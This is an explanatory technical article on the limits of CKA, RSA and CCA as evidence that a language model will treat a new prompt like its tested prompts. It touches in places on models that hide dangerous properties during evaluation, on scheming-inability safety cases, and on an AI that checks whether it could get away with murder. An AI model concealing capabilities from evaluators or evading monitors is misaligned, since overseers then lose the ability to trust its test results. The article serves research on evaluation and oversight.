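# Why dataset-level similarity indices such as CKA cannot certify that a single input is processed like tested inputs

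## What the three indices compute and the claim they are asked to support

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are statistical methods for comparing the internal activity of neural networks. Each takes the activity that a set of inputs produces in two places, such as two layers of one network or the same layer of two networks, and summarizes their similarity as a single number. A higher number means the two patterns of activity are more alike. RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions, individuals and species. CCA is an old method from multivariate statistics, and researchers began using CKA to study neural networks in 2019. All three are dataset-level indices, meaning that the number describes the whole set of inputs. People who want to show that an AI system is safe have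 good reason to ask whether it also supports any conclusion about one particular input.

Suppose a developer tests a language model on several thousand prompts and finds its answers acceptable. The developer then records the model's internal activity on those prompts and on prompts of a newer kind, and computes a CKA of 0.95 between the two records. This calculation requires a rule for pairing each old prompt with a new one, which is a separate difficulty. From the acceptable answers and the high score, the developer might conclude that the model handles the new prompts by the same internal process, and so will behave well on the particular new prompt a user has just typed. That conclusion depends on two inferences, either of which could fail even if the other holds. The first is from a score computed over many inputs to a claim about one input, and the second is from similar internal activity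 to the same underlying computation.

The argument is attractive because no test set contains every prompt that users will send. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that good test results predict behavior after release only if the model has the right internal mechanism, and that behavioral tests cannot identify the mechanism. Two models may produce identical outputs, one by using robust features and the other by using a brittle shortcut. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply the point to concealment, because a model that hides a dangerous property during evaluation produces the same test results as a model that never had it. They propose that when developers voluntarily give outside evaluators access to a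 model before release, the access should also cover internal evidence, including comparisons of the model before and after training.

Reviewers have found the same gap in an actual safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Google DeepMind wrote this one to show that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its overseers. One objection in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is that the evaluations measured behavior in specific tasks, while the claim was about the absence of dangerous internal capabilities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly distinguishes refusing particular wordings of a harmful request from avoiding the harm itself. Benchmark results are evidence of harm avoidance only to the extent that they hold for reworded requests and new families of attack.

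Internal evidence would have to show whether a model produces its output on a new input for the normal reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.) On trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model may predict that the diamond will appear for that same reason, or because, say, a thief has tampered with the cameras. ARC distinguishes this problem from ordinary outlier detection, since a model may process a strange input in the usual way and an innocuous one in an unusual way. Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with ARC, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that good behavior on a training set does not guarantee that the model acts the same way elsewhere.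 He gave the example of an AI that keeps checking whether it could get away with murder and, during training, always finds that it could not.

Internal evidence can still help predict behavior on unfamiliar data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports an experiment with a large set of classifiers built on the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. All of them scored perfectly on familiar synthetic data but followed different rules on unfamiliar data, and their internal representations of the familiar data predicted which rule each would follow. In one setting, the researchers could disable the internal structure that predicted the rule without changing behavior on the unfamiliar data, so the structure reliably indicated the rule but did not implement it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the internal features of the language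 model Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", provided the analysis holds for inputs unlike those it came from.

CKA is already used for similar purposes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) applies it to a single language model given the same user inputs under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, once on 300 harmful prompts and once on 300 harmless ones, and divides the drift on the harmful prompts (one minus CKA) by the drift on the harmless ones. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27 in layers 20 to 26, where a value above 1 indicates change specific to safety. Each CKA value in that ratio describes 300 prompts at once.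 A reader could easily draw a conclusion about a 301st prompt from such values, and whether that inference is sound depends on what the indices compute.

### From activations to a matrix

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. If we run $n$ inputs through the network and record one layer's activations for each input as a row, we get a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls this matrix a representation. Researchers have to make some choices before they can build it. Image networks produce grids of activations, which researchers flatten into one long row. Language models produce activations for every token (a word or a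 piece of one), so researchers must decide whether a row holds the last token's activations, an average over all tokens, or something else.

A comparison needs two such matrices, or views. $X$ has $p_1$ neurons, $Y$ has $p_2$ neurons, and row $i$ of both belongs to the same input. Subtracting one view from the other does not work across networks, because the widths may differ, and even when they match, neuron 5 of one network has no particular connection with neuron 5 of another. The three indices avoid this problem in different ways.

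### Centered kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) first compares inputs with each other within each view, which avoids having to match neurons between views. Most studies use linear CKA, which is calculated as follows.

The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table of the dot products between every pair of rows of $X$. Entry $K_{ij}$ is the sum of the neuron-by-neuron products of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, and it measures how similar the two inputs are according to the first view. The Gram matrix for the second view is $L = YY^\top$, which is the same size as $K$ even if the two views have different numbers of neurons.

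The next step is to center $K$ and $L$ by computing $K' = HKH$ and $L' = HLH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is the centering matrix. This has the same effect as subtracting each neuron's average activation from its column before taking dot products. Without centering, a constant that all inputs share would make every pair look similar.

Finally, string out the $n^2$ entries of each centered table as one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

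$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K'_{ij}L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K'^{2}_{ij}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L'^{2}_{ij}}}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. The numerator, divided by $(n-1)^2$, is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

HSIC grows when the activations grow, so CKA removes this dependence by dividing the HSIC between the two views by the geometric mean of each view's HSIC with itself. When the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero, linear CKA equals $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 / (\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F)$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Comparing tables of inputs therefore amounts to summing the squared covariances between every neuron of one view and every neuron of the other.

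The kernel version replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity between two inputs. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which decreases with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a small bandwidth gives more weight to agreement among near neighbors and less to the overall geometry. It also describes an unbiased variant that removes the score inflation that occurs at small sample sizes.

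A case with four inputs is small enough to work by hand. The first view has one neuron and the second has two.

| Input | View 1, neuron a | View 2, neuron b | View 2, neuron c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Neuron a has an average of 2, so its centered activations are 1, 1, −1, −1. Neurons b and c already average zero. The centered Gram matrices are

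$$K' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & -2\\ 0 & 2 & -2 & 0\\ 0 & -2 & 2 & 0\\ -2 & 0 & 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $K'$ and $L'$ entry by entry and adding the products gives 16. The squared entries of $K'$ add up to 16 and those of $L'$ to 32, so CKA is $16/(\sqrt{16}\sqrt{32}) \approx 0.71$. The first view puts inputs 1 and 2 at one point and inputs 3 and 4 at another, while the second puts the four inputs at the corners of a square. Both views separate the two pairs, but only the second separates the members of each pair. Because CKA adds all sixteen products into one sum, nobody can tell from 0.71 which inputs or pairs the two views match on.

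### Representational similarity analysis

RSA uses distances where linear CKA uses dot products. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) characterizes a representation by the distances between its response patterns to different stimuli. For each view, these distances form an $n \times n$ dissimilarity matrix. The matrix is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so only the entries above the diagonal carry information. The usual last step is to compute Spearman's rank correlation between those entries in the two matrices. This correlation depends only on the order of the distances.

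The four-input example has six pairs of inputs. The squared distances for pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4 are, in that order, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 in the first view and 4, 4, 8, 8, 4, 4 in the second. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.50, while the CKA for the same activations is 0.71.

The discrepancy comes mostly from mean-centering. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that RSA and CKA largely coincide once RSA includes this step. In the example, subtracting the row and column averages from the first view's full $4 \times 4$ table of squared distances and adding back the grand average gives exactly $-2K'$. The same calculation gives $-2L'$ for the second view, so the cosine between the two centered tables is again 0.71. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses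 the same relation to connect RSA with a distance built from the centered Gram matrices. Limitations that follow from CKA's structure will usually apply to RSA too, although the rank correlation changes the details.

### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA goes back to the neurons. It looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ whose values across the $n$ inputs correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. The search then repeats for a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with those already found in their own views, and continues until the narrower view has no directions left. With $p_1$ neurons in the narrower view, the summary score is the average of the squared correlations:

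$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1} \rho_i^2$$

Some studies average the correlations without squaring them. In the four-input example, the first view has a single neuron, and neuron b correlates perfectly with it, so the score is 1.

Two refinements of CCA are meant to make it less sensitive to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the strongest principal components of each set of activations, enough to account for a fixed share of the variance (often 99%), and then runs CCA on them. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but gives more weight to canonical correlations whose directions account for more of the original activations.

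### Which changes leave the scores alone

The same four inputs have now produced 0.71, 0.50 and 1. To see why the indices disagree, change the scale of neuron c. If its activations are three times as large, CKA falls to 0.11 and the RSA correlation to 0. If they shrink to a tenth, CKA rises to 1.00 after rounding and RSA to 0.87. CCA stays at 1 throughout, because it can give neuron c any weight it likes, including none. Kornblith and colleagues express the relation in a formula: linear CKA resembles CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the variance that they explain. (Inputs with very large activations can therefore dominate the score.)

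The table lists which changes to one view leave each score unchanged. Orthogonal transformations rotate or reflect the whole cloud of points in activation space. Invertible linear maps can also stretch or shear the cloud, but they cannot flatten it.

| Index | Reordering the neurons | Rotation or reflection | One positive factor for all activations | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
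| Linear HSIC | unchanged | unchanged | changes | changes |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if the same components survive the cut |
| PWCCA | unchanged | changes | unchanged | changes |

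Researchers wanted these invariances because they were comparing different networks. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) points out that the order of neurons is arbitrary, so two networks that differ only in that order should count as identical. The argument for extending invariance to all invertible linear maps is that a difference the next layer can undo is not a real difference. If a matrix $A$ transforms the activations and $A^{-1}$ transforms the weights applied to them, the next layer's output does not change.

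Kornblith and colleagues reject this reasoning, mainly on the basis of a short proof. Take two representations $X$ and $Y$ of the same $n$ inputs with $p$ neurons each, where $p$ is at least $n$, and assume that both have rank $n$, meaning that no input's row is a weighted sum of the other rows. Then $XA = Y$ for some invertible matrix $A$. To construct $A$, add rows to $X$ and to $Y$ (bases of their null spaces will do) until both are square and invertible, call the results $X'$ and $Y'$, and set $A = X'^{-1}Y'$. If an index $s$ is unchanged by invertible linear maps, then for any third representation $Z$, $s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$. Since $X$ and $Y$ were arbitrary, the index gives every such representation the same score against $Z$.

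In the four-input example, adding a neuron with activations 1, −1, −1, 1 to the second view makes CCA return 1 whatever the activations of neuron a, provided that they are not all equal. Centering removes one dimension, so three neurons are enough to cause this collapse with four inputs. Linear CKA avoids the collapse because it changes when the activations are stretched. With the extra neuron and the original activations of neuron a, linear CKA is 0.58. Layers of language models commonly have thousands of neurons, so plain CCA is useless for a set of 300 prompts.

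Kornblith and colleagues also argue, less formally, that stretching the activations changes how a network learns, because gradient descent, the procedure that trains these networks, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar large principal components. An index that ignores the relative scale of different directions misses this similarity, so they chose rotations and overall scaling as the differences to disregard.

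The argument from tested prompts to a new prompt usually concerns a single network, where the case for these invariances is weaker. The neurons are the same for every prompt, and the next layer has fixed weights. Reversing the sign of every activation at one layer leaves linear CKA with the original at exactly 1, although the next layer would receive the negative of its usual input. This invariance is sensible for comparing separately trained networks, each with its own next layer, but poorly suited to checking whether one network will process a new prompt as it processed the tested ones.

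### The layer-matching test

Much of CKA's popularity comes from one experiment. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks with the same design but different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they used a similarity index to find the most similar layer in another. A good index should match each layer to the one at the same depth. Random guessing among the nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. They then repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders, each with 12 sublayers, trained to translate English into German. The Transformer results depend on where in the sublayer the activations are taken, so the table gives the range over four locations.

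| Index | Convolutional networks, % correct | Transformer encoders, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA (bandwidth 0.4 of the median distance) | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| Linear regression from one view to the other | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |

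On the image networks, CCA and its refinements did about as well as guessing, and linear CKA was nearly perfect. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) uses linear CKA to compare networks of different widths and depths, and cites this validation for the choice. In the Transformer half of the experiment, which gets less attention, every index passed, and linear CKA trailed plain CCA at three of the four places. The CCA family may have done better there partly because the test used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of neurons in such a layer.

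The 99.3% result means that, over a whole set of images, the matching layer nearly always scored higher than the other layers. It does not show how high a score must be before two layers count as doing the same thing, and it involves no judgment about any single image. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, describe the layer test as grounding by design, meaning that the experimenters arrange groups of representations that ought to resemble each other and check whether the measure's scores reflect this. They also note that no general ground truth for similarity exists. Their six tests range from telling apart models that rely on different features to tracking differences in individual predictions. All six evaluate a measure on pairs of whole representations, so a measure could pass them all and still be a poor guide to a particular input.

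## Comparing a tested set with a new set when the inputs differ

All three indices require corresponding rows of the two views to belong to the same input. A developer who wants to compare tested prompts with new ones has one network, one layer and two sets with no prompt in common. Tested prompt 7 has no particular connection with new prompt 7, and the sets may differ in size. The CKA between the tested set and the new set is therefore undefined until the developer chooses a rule for pairing new prompts with tested ones.

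In the formula for CKA, each product $K'_{ij}L'_{ij}$ multiplies the similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ in one view by their similarity in the other. If the second view holds different prompts, the product combines similarities from two unrelated pairs of prompts that happen to have the same row numbers. RSA and CCA have the same problem, because RSA also matches its two lists of distances by row number and CCA correlates weighted sums across rows.

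Suppose a layer has a single neuron, and its activations on four tested prompts are 3, 3, 1 and 1. On four new prompts it produces the same four values. The developer could list the new prompts in several orders:

| Activations of the new prompts, in the order listed | Linear CKA | RSA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network and the prompts are the same, yet CKA is either 1 or 0 depending on the order of the list. The last order pairs every strong activation with a weak one, and CKA is still 1 because it squares the covariance, which removes its sign. Of the six distinct orders, two give a CKA of 1 and four give 0, so a random order gives 1/3 on average.

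The effect is just as clear on real data. In *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (2024), Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues compared an image network's activations on 5,000 photographs with a language network's activations on their captions. CKA was 0.72 when every photograph was paired with its own caption. Shuffling 20% of the pairs reduced it to 0.46, 60% to 0.13, and all of them to 0.01. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) reports the same steady decline on three datasets.

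A wrong pairing can also score well if each item is given the partner of a similar item. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, gave every photograph the caption of a similar photograph, so that none kept its own. CKA was 0.66, well above the 0.46 they got from a random re-pairing that kept 80% of the original pairs. Two human annotators both judged about 61% of the substituted captions to be wrong. CKA stayed high because it adds up agreement over all pairs of items, and the items in most pairs have little to do with each other. Pairs in which one caption was among the other's ten nearest neighbors made up 1.7% of the total and contributed 0.26% of the score.

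If a developer pairs each new prompt with the most similar tested prompt, a high CKA might show only that the network separates chemistry questions from requests for poems in both sets, not that it treats any one chemistry question like its partner. Searching for the pairing with the highest CKA does not help either. In each of three matching problems, Weng and colleagues found more than 120 swaps of two captions that raised the score above that of the correct pairing, so even a perfect search would return a wrong pairing.

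### One network already has shared coordinates

An index that ignores rotations discards useful information here, because tested and new prompts pass through the same neurons. Klabunde and colleagues make a similar point about classifier outputs, where each column is the score for a fixed class. An index that ignores column order would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if they assigned 100% probability to different classes.

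Weng and colleagues measured how much this can reduce performance in a model that places images and captions in one common space and matches them by position. Rotating all the caption activations left CKA unchanged, but the model ranked the right match first 47.2 percentage points less often. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which compares language models trained on clean and on noisy data, notes that a pure rotation would keep CKA near 1 no matter how low the cosine between the two models' activations for an individual input fell.

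Centering also discards each set's average activation. If the four new prompts in the example had activations of 103, 103, 101 and 101, CKA with the first ordering would still be 1. A developer checking whether new prompts produce activations close to those of the tested prompts would want to know about this shift of 100. Subtracting one set's average activation from the other's reveals it, and the subtraction is meaningful because both sets use the same coordinates.

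### Five possible comparisons

There are at least five ways to turn two different input sets into a comparison related to CKA.

| Construction | What goes in | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary pairing | One network; tested and new inputs matched in whatever order they come | Very little, since each set's own spread can raise the score |
| Altered copies | One network; each input matched with an edited version of itself | The edit preserves most of the similarity structure among the inputs |
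| Difference between CKA maps | One network; CKA between every two layers, computed separately on each set | The layers relate to each other differently on the two sets (this is a measure of dissimilarity) |
| Two models | The new inputs only, passed through two networks | Both networks arrange the new inputs in a similar way |
| Covariance alignment | One network; a table for each set of how its neurons vary together | The activations of both sets extend mainly along the same directions |

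### Arbitrary pairing

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses arbitrary pairing as its definition of no relationship. The researchers shuffle the rows of one view many times, recompute the score each time, and treat the results as what chance alone produces. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average of linear CKA over all possible pairings of $n$ rows:

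$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(K')\,\mathrm{PR}(L')}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}(K') = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,K')^2}{\|K'\|_F^2}$$

PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions along which a set's activations vary. It equals 1 when they all vary along a single line and $p$ when they vary equally in $p$ directions. In the one-neuron example both ratios are 1 and $n$ is 4, so the formula gives the average of 1/3 found above. With 300 prompts in each set and a participation ratio of 150 for both, the average is about 0.50. Each ratio describes only one set, so a score of 0.50 in that case would give no information about how the sets are related. The unbiased variant of CKA averages zero under random pairing, with a typical deviation of about 0.005 for 300 prompts. This correction removes the misleading baseline, but the prompts in the two sets still don't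 correspond to each other.

Some researchers nevertheless read such scores as measures of similarity between kinds of data. In *Adapter Naturally Serves as Decoupler for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation*, Tong, Ma and colleagues (2025) computed CKA between an image network's activations on its training dataset and on four other datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. Their definition of CKA does not include a rule for pairing inputs from two datasets. The scores fell from 0.41–0.54 to 0.34–0.46 after the researchers attached and trained a small module called an adapter, and they concluded that the adapter had captured information specific to one kind of data. If the pairing was arbitrary, the scores may instead have fallen because the adapter concentrated the activations in fewer directions, which would lower the expected score even if the relation between the datasets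 had not changed.

### Altered copies

When new inputs are edited versions of tested ones, each can naturally be paired with its original. *The System Prompt Illusion* matches each token of a user's query with the same token of the same query under a different system prompt. The rows are tokens, so each CKA value describes one query, and the researchers average over 100 queries. They count a layer as modified if the average falls below 0.95. In 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, system prompts about safety modified 7.3% of layers on average, compared with 50.3% for prompts that assigned the model a persona.

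Activations can still differ in this setting when CKA is high. A simple classifier could tell the category of system prompt from the activations at every layer, including layers where CKA was above 0.95. Two properties of CKA could help explain this. First, a system prompt that adds the same vector to every row leaves CKA at exactly 1, because centering removes the vector. Second, the paper proves that for small changes in activations, the drop in CKA depends on the square of the change. For a single neuron, a change that is uncorrelated with the original activations and 10% as large as their variation gives a CKA of $1/(1+0.1^2)$, or about 0.99. Such a change would have to be about 23% as large to push CKA below 0.95.

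Comparing the two sets can still reveal differences that matter for behavior. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compares images with their adversarial versions, which attackers design to make a network fail. Ordinary networks represented the two versions quite differently, while networks trained to resist such attacks represented them similarly.

Even with altered copies, the rows may not match. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the language model GPT-2 on passages with typing errors, synonyms and other changes, and compared its activations with those for the clean text. A typing error can change how a word is divided into tokens, so every later token may move to a different row. The researchers cut all passages to 128 tokens, which made the matrices the same size but did not realign the tokens. Of the six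 kinds of edit, random character changes and typing errors produced the lowest CKA values, but the researchers warn that these values reflect both real changes in the representation and misaligned rows.

When the rows do match, a developer can also take the cosine between each input and its altered copy, which avoids pooling the inputs. Either way, every new input must have a tested original, and a prompt that a user writes from scratch has none.

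### CKA maps and pairs of models

The next two constructions avoid the pairing problem by never comparing a tested input with a new one. A CKA map is a table of the CKA between each pair of layers in a network on one set of inputs. Both layers receive the same inputs, so the rows of their activation matrices match automatically. The developer makes one map from the tested set and another from the new set, then averages the absolute differences between their entries. The sets can differ in size, but the chance level of ordinary CKA depends on the number of inputs, so the comparison would be fairer with sets of equal size or the unbiased variant.

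The other option is to run two models on the new set, one trained on data like the tested set and one trained on data like the new set. A high CKA between matching layers suggests that the first model arranges the new inputs much as a model trained for them would. Training the second model usually requires labeled data from the new setting, which the developer often lacks.

Vance and Flynn (2024), in *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity*, tested both methods, along with arbitrary pairing, on networks that estimate heart rate from video. They assembled 21 domains from five datasets. Some domains were whole datasets, and others were single activities such as playing a video game, holding one's breath or putting a hand in ice water. In one, a pulsating light shone on people's faces to fool the network. Vance and Flynn trained five networks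 on each domain and measured their errors, in beats per minute, on the other domains. For each training domain, they calculated the correlation between each measure and the error across the test domains. They then combined each measure's 21 correlations into one composite value.

| Measure | Composite correlation with error | Range across training domains |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary pairing | −0.125 | −0.506 to 0.287 |
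| Difference between CKA maps | 0.781 | −0.037 to 0.936 |
| Similarity of two models | −0.896 | −0.933 to −0.792 |

A useful similarity measure should fall as error rises, and a useful difference measure should rise with it. Arbitrary pairing barely tracked error, while both of the other measures tracked it closely. Vance and Flynn attribute the failure of arbitrary pairing to incidental mismatches. For example, two videos may show the same heart rate but have beats at different moments, so lining up their activations produces a low score unrelated to a change of domain. Arbitrary pairing did give low scores on the test domain with the pulsating light, so it can reveal an extreme shift.

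The two strong results warrant some caution because 18 of the 21 domains are activities from just two datasets, so they are not really independent, and all the networks have the same six-layer design. The map difference was large whenever the test domain was the one with the pulsating light. For networks trained on that domain, the correlation between map difference and error disappeared (−0.037). Part of the composite value may therefore come from agreement on this one unusual domain. The map difference was only modestly useful for choosing a network for an unlabeled domain. Networks chosen this way had an average error of 6.9 beats per minute, compared with 7.3 for an average network and 5.5 for the best available one.

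More importantly, each point in the correlations represents a whole domain, pairing the average error over all its videos with a single number for that domain. A correlation of −0.896 helps predict that a network will do worse on people playing games than on people resting, but not which person's heart rate it will get wrong. A domain with a low average error can still contain videos on which the network fails badly.

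*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that a CKA score from a finite set certifies only the representations in that sample, unless the sample is rich enough to determine the rest. It also shows that linear CKA can come arbitrarily close to zero for two networks that compute the same function, so a low score between two models does not prove that they behave differently on the new set.

### Covariance alignment

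The last construction does compare tested inputs directly with new ones, and it still needs no pairing. Let $X$ hold the activations of $n$ tested inputs and $Y$ those of $m$ new inputs, with the same neurons in the same order. For each set, compute a neuron-by-neuron table of average products, called second moments, and then take the cosine between the two tables:

$$C_X = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X, \qquad C_Y = \frac{1}{m}Y^\top Y, \qquad A = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(C_X C_Y)}{\|C_X\|_F\,\|C_Y\|_F}$$

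If we subtract each set's mean first, the tables are covariance matrices. Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, use that version to study image generators. They gradually add noise to two groups of images, such as two classes, and treat the groups as merged when the cosine gets close to 1.

The numerator $\mathrm{tr}(C_X C_Y)$ is the squared dot product between a tested input and a new input, averaged over all such pairs, so the order of the rows does not matter. Covariance alignment is linear CKA with the roles of inputs and neurons exchanged. It requires the two sets to have matching neurons rather than matching inputs, and they do when both come from the same network. Unlike CKA, it usually changes if we rotate the activations of only one set. It still cannot detect whether every new activation has been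 multiplied by −1, because that leaves $C_Y$ unchanged.

Covariance alignment is probably the most natural way to ask whether a new set occupies the same part of activation space as a tested set. The following example shows how little it can say about one member of the new set. Suppose that all the tested inputs lie along one direction $u$ and have length 1. The new set has 1,000 inputs, also of length 1. Of these, 999 lie along $u$, and one lies along a direction $v$ at right angles to it. Using second moments without subtracting the mean,

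$$C_X = uu^\top, \qquad C_Y = 0.999\,uu^\top + 0.001\,vv^\top$$

$$A = \frac{0.999}{\sqrt{0.999^2 + 0.001^2}} \approx 0.9999995$$

The unusual input's dot product with every tested input is exactly zero, yet the alignment differs from a perfect score only in the seventh decimal place. Even if 100 of the 1,000 new inputs lay along $v$, the alignment would still be about 0.994. Subtracting the means makes almost no difference if the inputs along $u$ are balanced around zero, but if they are all identical, the tested set has zero covariance and the cosine is undefined. By contrast, each new input's dot product with $u$ is 1 or −1 for the 999 ordinary inputs and 0 for the unusual one.

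## How little one unusual input changes the score

Covariance alignment hid one unusual input among 1,000 because it averages over all of them. CKA, RSA and CCA also combine many inputs, so they can hide an unusual input too, even when both views contain the same inputs, correctly paired. The calculations below show how far out of place one input can be while the score stays high. Those without a named source are derived here from the definitions of the three indices.

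### One request on the wrong side

Suppose a language model receives $n$ requests, half harmful and half harmless, and one neuron has an activation of +1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one. These activations are the first view. The second view is the same neuron's activations after further training, which are unchanged except that one harmful request now has an activation of −1. If later layers rely on this neuron when the model refuses a request, the model may now answer that harmful request.

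With one neuron per view, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of activations, $x$ and $y$. Multiplying them row by row gives +1 for $n-1$ requests and −1 for the one that moved, so the products add up to $n-2$. The first column has a mean of zero and its squares add up to $n$. The second has a mean of $-2/n$, so its squares add up to $n-4/n$ after centering. Centering $y$ does not change the sum of products, because $x$ adds up to zero. Therefore

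$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{(n-2)^2}{n\,(n-4/n)} = \frac{(n-2)^2}{n^2-4} = \frac{n-2}{n+2}$$

For 1,000 requests this is 998/1002, or 0.996. CCA gives exactly the same value because it also reduces to the squared correlation when each view has one neuron. The RSA rank correlation also rounds to 0.996. CKA with an RBF kernel gives the same value as linear CKA because the kernel takes only two values in this example, one for requests on the same side and one for requests on opposite sides, and centering and normalization remove the difference from the linear version.

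The moved request has gone from one extreme to the other, and its PNKA score, which is computed separately for each input, is −0.998, close to the minimum of −1. The same move would lower CKA to 0.33 if there were only four requests. With 1,000, the two sets of representations still match on the other 999 requests, which account for nearly all of the score.

If $m$ harmful requests move to the harmless side, the same steps give

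$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{n-2m}{n+2m}$$

Solving for $m$ shows how many requests can be on the wrong side before the score falls below a chosen threshold.

| Lowest acceptable CKA | Largest share of requests on the wrong side | Out of 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.63% | 263 |
| 0.95 | 1.28% | 128 |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.999 | 0.025% | 2 |

Only half of the requests are harmful, so 263 is more than 5% of the harmful ones. The score is also the same whether the requests that moved are a random sample or every request in the set about one particular poison, a difference that would matter a great deal to a developer. The 0.95 threshold that *The System Prompt Illusion* used to decide whether a layer had changed would let 128 such requests through here.

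### When the distinction is a small part of the activity

A real layer represents many things besides harmfulness, which makes the problem worse. For example, a second neuron could record the topic of each request as +1 or −1, unrelated to harmfulness and identical in both views. If the harm neuron is now either +1/3 or −1/3, it accounts for a tenth of the total variance. With 1,000 requests, moving one request to the wrong side then lowers CKA by only about 0.00005.

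In fact, the harm neuron could stop working altogether. Suppose the further training scrambles it, leaving half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones on the wrong side, with no relation to topic. CKA is then

$$\frac{1}{1+(1/3)^4} = \frac{81}{82} \approx 0.988$$

The fourth power appears because CKA compares squared covariances, so a neuron's weight in the score depends on the square of its variance.

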